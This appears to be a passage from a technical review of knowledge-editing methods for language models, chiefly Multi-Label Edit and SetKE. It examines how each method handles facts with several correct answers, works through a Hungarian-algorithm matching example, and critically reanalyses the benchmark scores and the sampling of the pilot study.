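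A model may also contain other edits that should stay. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, shrink individual entries within the largest components instead of removing whole components. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, removing whole components left the output unchanged for only 21% of the edits that should have stayed, compared with 74% for the selective method. They also report a Kullback–Leibler divergence between outputs, which could reflect a change in co-held answers, but they use zsRE and CounterFact and don't score those answers separately.

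### Writing several correct answers together

Li and colleagues propose Multi-Label Edit to reduce distortion. It writes three correct objects for the same subject and relation in one MEMIT batch, which moves the layer's output toward the mean of their target values.

On the hard split with GPT-J, this lowers MEMIT's distortion from 13.50 to 2.72 and its ignore rate from 72.03% to 3.84%, but the success rate also falls from 99.72% to 80.34%. The success rate falls less on GPT-J's easy split, from 99.52% to 93.96%, and by at most about three points on GPT-2 XL. Averaging three values probably weakens each of them, which matters most where MEMIT alone almost always succeeds.

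The test also scores some of the answers that Multi-Label Edit trains on. Suppose a subject has five correct answers, and the method trains on the one to be restored and two others. The ignore rate then covers four answers, two of which were trained. Even if GPT-J's 3.84% ignore rate came entirely from the untrained answers, only about 8% of them would have lost probability. So the benefit probably extends beyond the trained answers, unless most subjects have only three correct answers.

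A low ignore rate doesn't mean that the model has returned to its original state, because the rate only penalizes decreases in the probability of correct answers. Multi-Label Edit could make every correct answer much more probable than before and still score 0%. Like APP, Multi-Label Edit needs a list of correct answers, but it doesn't need wrong ones.

The paper's example of the method is slightly misleading. It changes Joe Biden's birthplace to Florida and trains the model on "Florida" and "America", which express one fact at two levels of detail, whereas the schools and awards in the test data are separate answers.

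### Matching old predictions to new targets

Multi-Label Edit reinforces answers that are already correct. *SetKE* instead aims to replace a whole answer set O with another set O*. Its test data, EditSet, comes from Wikidata and covers 710 relations, but the experiments use a subset with 31 common relations and 40,904 cases. Every case in the subset has at least three objects, and a little over half have exactly three.

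Wei and colleagues motivate the method with a Roman Empire example in which Asia stays in the answer set. But their published sample from EditSet replaces every answer, changing the Byzantine Empire's continents from {Europe, Africa, Asia} to {Oceania, Antarctica, North America}. It therefore can't test whether an edit keeps an old answer that should stay.

SetKE treats the model's predictions as a set of slots and assigns each target object to one of them. If there are more slots than targets, it assigns empty targets to the remaining slots. It chooses the assignment that maximizes the sum of the probabilities that the slots give to their assigned targets. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning workers to jobs, finds this assignment without trying every possibility.

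The example below uses invented probabilities for three slots. The last two columns show the costs during the algorithm, in percentage points.

| Target | Probabilities in slots 1, 2, 3 (%) | Costs after subtracting minima | Costs after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 50, 40, 10 | 0, 10, 30 | 0, 0, 20 |
| Antarctica | 40, 10, 10 | 0, 30, 20 | 0, 20, 10 |
| North America | 10, 30, 20 | 20, 0, 0 | 30, 0, 0 |

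The algorithm starts with the negative probabilities as costs. It subtracts the lowest cost in each row from that row, then does the same for each column. This doesn't change which assignment is best, because every assignment uses each row and column once. The aim is to find three zeros in different rows and columns.

In the third column of the table, Oceania and Antarctica both have their only zero in slot 1, so they can't be given zeros in different slots. Two lines cover all the zeros, one through slot 1 and one through the row for North America. The algorithm subtracts the smallest uncovered value, 10, from every uncovered value and adds it where the two lines cross. Antarctica can now take slot 1, Oceania slot 2 and North America slot 3. Their original probabilities add up to 100 points. Giving Oceania its best slot first would have led to a total of at most 90.

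### From the matching to the weights

After the matching, SetKE searches for a change δ to the hidden state at the chosen layer, minimizing

loss(δ) = −Σⱼ log P_δ(yⱼ | x) + D_KL( P_δ(next token | x′) ‖ P(next token | x′) )

Here x is the editing prompt and x′ has the form "Byzantine Empire is a". The second term provides the same kind of protection that ROME uses. SetKE then spreads δ over several layers (13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL) and updates each with MEMIT's formula. Because the whole set has a single δ, its members don't require different outputs from the same key.

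It is unclear what the matching contributes. Wei and colleagues take it from object detection, where a network can return many predictions at once. A language model gives only one next-token distribution per prompt, and the paper doesn't explain how the method obtains separate slots. Its loss conditions every target on the same prompt x. If all the slots share that distribution, every assignment gives the same total loss.

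In that case, SetKE's objective is close to MEMIT-Merge's, and any old answer that should remain has to be among the targets. The matching could still matter if the slots represented successive items in a list, since each item would then have its own distribution.

### SetKE's scores

The table shows results for 10,000 edits from EditSet on GPT-2 XL. Generalization is the success rate on reworded prompts, and locality is measured on other subjects.

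| Editor, GPT-2 XL | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 65.66 | 50.97 | 51.24 |
| KN | 35.93 | 35.86 | 55.29 |
| MEND | 89.58 | 81.58 | 18.52 |
| MEMIT | 61.12 | 55.07 | 54.11 |
| ROME | 75.27 | 73.58 | 53.62 |
| SetKE | 95.90 | 91.68 | 54.14 |

SetKE is clearly ahead on efficacy, but this score gives partial credit. According to the paper's appendix, efficacy compares each new object with one old object and averages the results over the set, so a set in which two of three new objects pass scores 67%. If every set had three objects, SetKE's 95.90% would mean that between 88% and 96% of sets passed all three comparisons. For ROME, the range would be 26% to 75%.

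Even if the model passes every comparison, the new set may not have replaced the old one. Suppose the model gives Oceania 30% against Europe's 20%, Antarctica 10% against Africa's 5%, and North America 4% against Asia's 3%. Efficacy is 100%, but Europe, an old answer, is more probable than two of the new ones, Antarctica and North America.

No score measures whether the model keeps old answers. In the Roman Empire example, Asia belongs to both sets. If the test paired Asia with itself, the inequality P(Asia) > P(Asia) could never hold, and keeping the answer would count as a failure. The locality score doesn't measure this either, because it tests other subjects.

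Locality is also hard to interpret here. All the editors except MEND score between 51% and 55%, including KN, whose edits mostly fail. The test may be too noisy to distinguish them. It can also mark a correct answer wrong, as CounterFact's neighborhood test can. In the Byzantine sample, North America is a new object in the edit but also a correct answer for a neighboring subject, the Hispanic Monarchy.

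### Larger sets and joined answers

Wei and colleagues also tested 3,000 cases on GPT-2 XL, grouped by the number of objects. All the editors did worse on larger sets, and ROME and MEMIT declined most. ROME's decline would be expected if it writes the new objects one after another and each edit partly overwrites the last. If the final object always becomes more probable than its old counterpart, and each earlier one does so 63% of the time, average efficacy is 75% for three objects but 68% for eight. SetKE avoids successive overwriting, but it still has to divide the probability among more objects.

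On GPT-J, they compared separate objects with a single string that joins them, such as "Oceania, Antarctica, North America". The table gives efficacy and generalization for 7,500 edits.

| Editor, GPT-J | Efficacy, separate (%) | Efficacy, joined (%) | Generalization, separate (%) | Generalization, joined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 51.62 | 44.53 | 39.92 | 37.20 |
| MEND | 91.33 | 67.64 | 82.60 | 63.37 |
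| MEMIT | 67.51 | 82.31 | 56.04 | 64.00 |
| ROME | 80.54 | 85.86 | 79.90 | 82.57 |
| SetKE | 90.08 | 89.43 | 90.76 | 68.68 |

Joining the objects helps ROME and MEMIT, probably because they no longer have to write one new answer over another. The objects also no longer compete for the same next token, since the model predicts Antarctica only after it has written Oceania. But the edit trains one particular order, and SetKE does much worse on reworded prompts when the objects are joined.

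The paper presents this comparison as a test of the matching step, but the comparison also changes the form of the target. A cleaner test would keep the objects separate and assign them to the slots at random.

The matching doesn't seem to explain all of SetKE's advantage. In 3,000 edits from CounterFact, where each request has a single new object and so almost nothing to match, SetKE's efficacy on GPT-2 XL was 70.53%, compared with 56.67% for ROME. SetKE's MEMIT-style update may account for the difference, but the published comparison doesn't include MEMIT.

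### Does the pilot isolate facts with several answers?

Before introducing SetKE, Wei and colleagues compared existing editors on 500 normal and 500 overlapping triples from CounterFact. The published version of *SetKE* gives these scores:

| Editor | Efficacy, normal (%) | Efficacy, overlapping (%) | Locality, normal (%) | Locality, overlapping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 95.60 | 86.86 | 40.44 | 21.84 |
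| ROME | 99.60 | 74.32 | 75.36 | 48.93 |
| MEMIT | 94.20 | 70.09 | 77.04 | 49.12 |

The difference is large, but its meaning depends on which overlapping triples they chose. In their census of 10,000 CounterFact triples, most overlaps were between different subjects with the same object, and only 315 triples shared a subject and a relation. A random sample of 500 overlapping triples would therefore contain about 17 with several recorded answers. Even if they used all 315, at least 185 of the 500 would be of another type. They could have found 500 such triples in the full dataset, which is more than twice as large, but only by selecting them deliberately.

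The scores suggest the sample wasn't random. About 94% of CounterFact triples overlap in some way, so if ROME's efficacy on typical overlapping triples were 74%, its average on the whole dataset would be about 76%, but Meng and colleagues reported 100% for single edits on GPT-2 XL. ROME's scores on the overlapping triples are close to its later scores on EditSet, where each case has several new objects.

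The pilot probably compared writing one new object with writing several for the same subject and relation. That would be evidence that successive edits overwrite each other, but it wouldn't show what happens to the subject's other correct answers when an edit writes only one new object.

*Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) divides facts more directly, by whether a subject has one object or several under the same relation. Hypertension, for example, is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. Even before editing, BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text, was more than twice as accurate on facts with one object. Part of this gap is due to scoring, because a model can give a correct answer that is marked wrong for not being the one on record. Comparing the two kinds of fact after editing therefore also requires their scores from before editing, which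 SetKE's pilot doesn't report.

### Shared neurons

Wei and colleagues argue that the overwriting happens because facts with the same subject and relation share neurons. They examined 500 cases in GPT-2 with knowledge attribution, which estimates how much each MLP neuron contributes to an object's probability by adding up the neuron's effect as its activation rises from zero to its normal value. The main text shows one representative case, in which the neurons for three facts overlap heavily, and the appendix adds heatmaps for 20 more. But they don't report an overall measure of overlap for the 500 cases, or one for facts that don't share a subject and relation.

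Some overlap is also inevitable because Europe, Africa and Asia are all answers to the same prompt, so the model's activations are identical until it produces the first answer. A neuron that is highly active on that prompt can receive a high score for all three objects. It could also receive a high score for a wrong continent if it raised the probability of continents in general. Comparing correct and wrong answers on the same prompt would help separate neurons that encode the facts from neurons that respond to the question.
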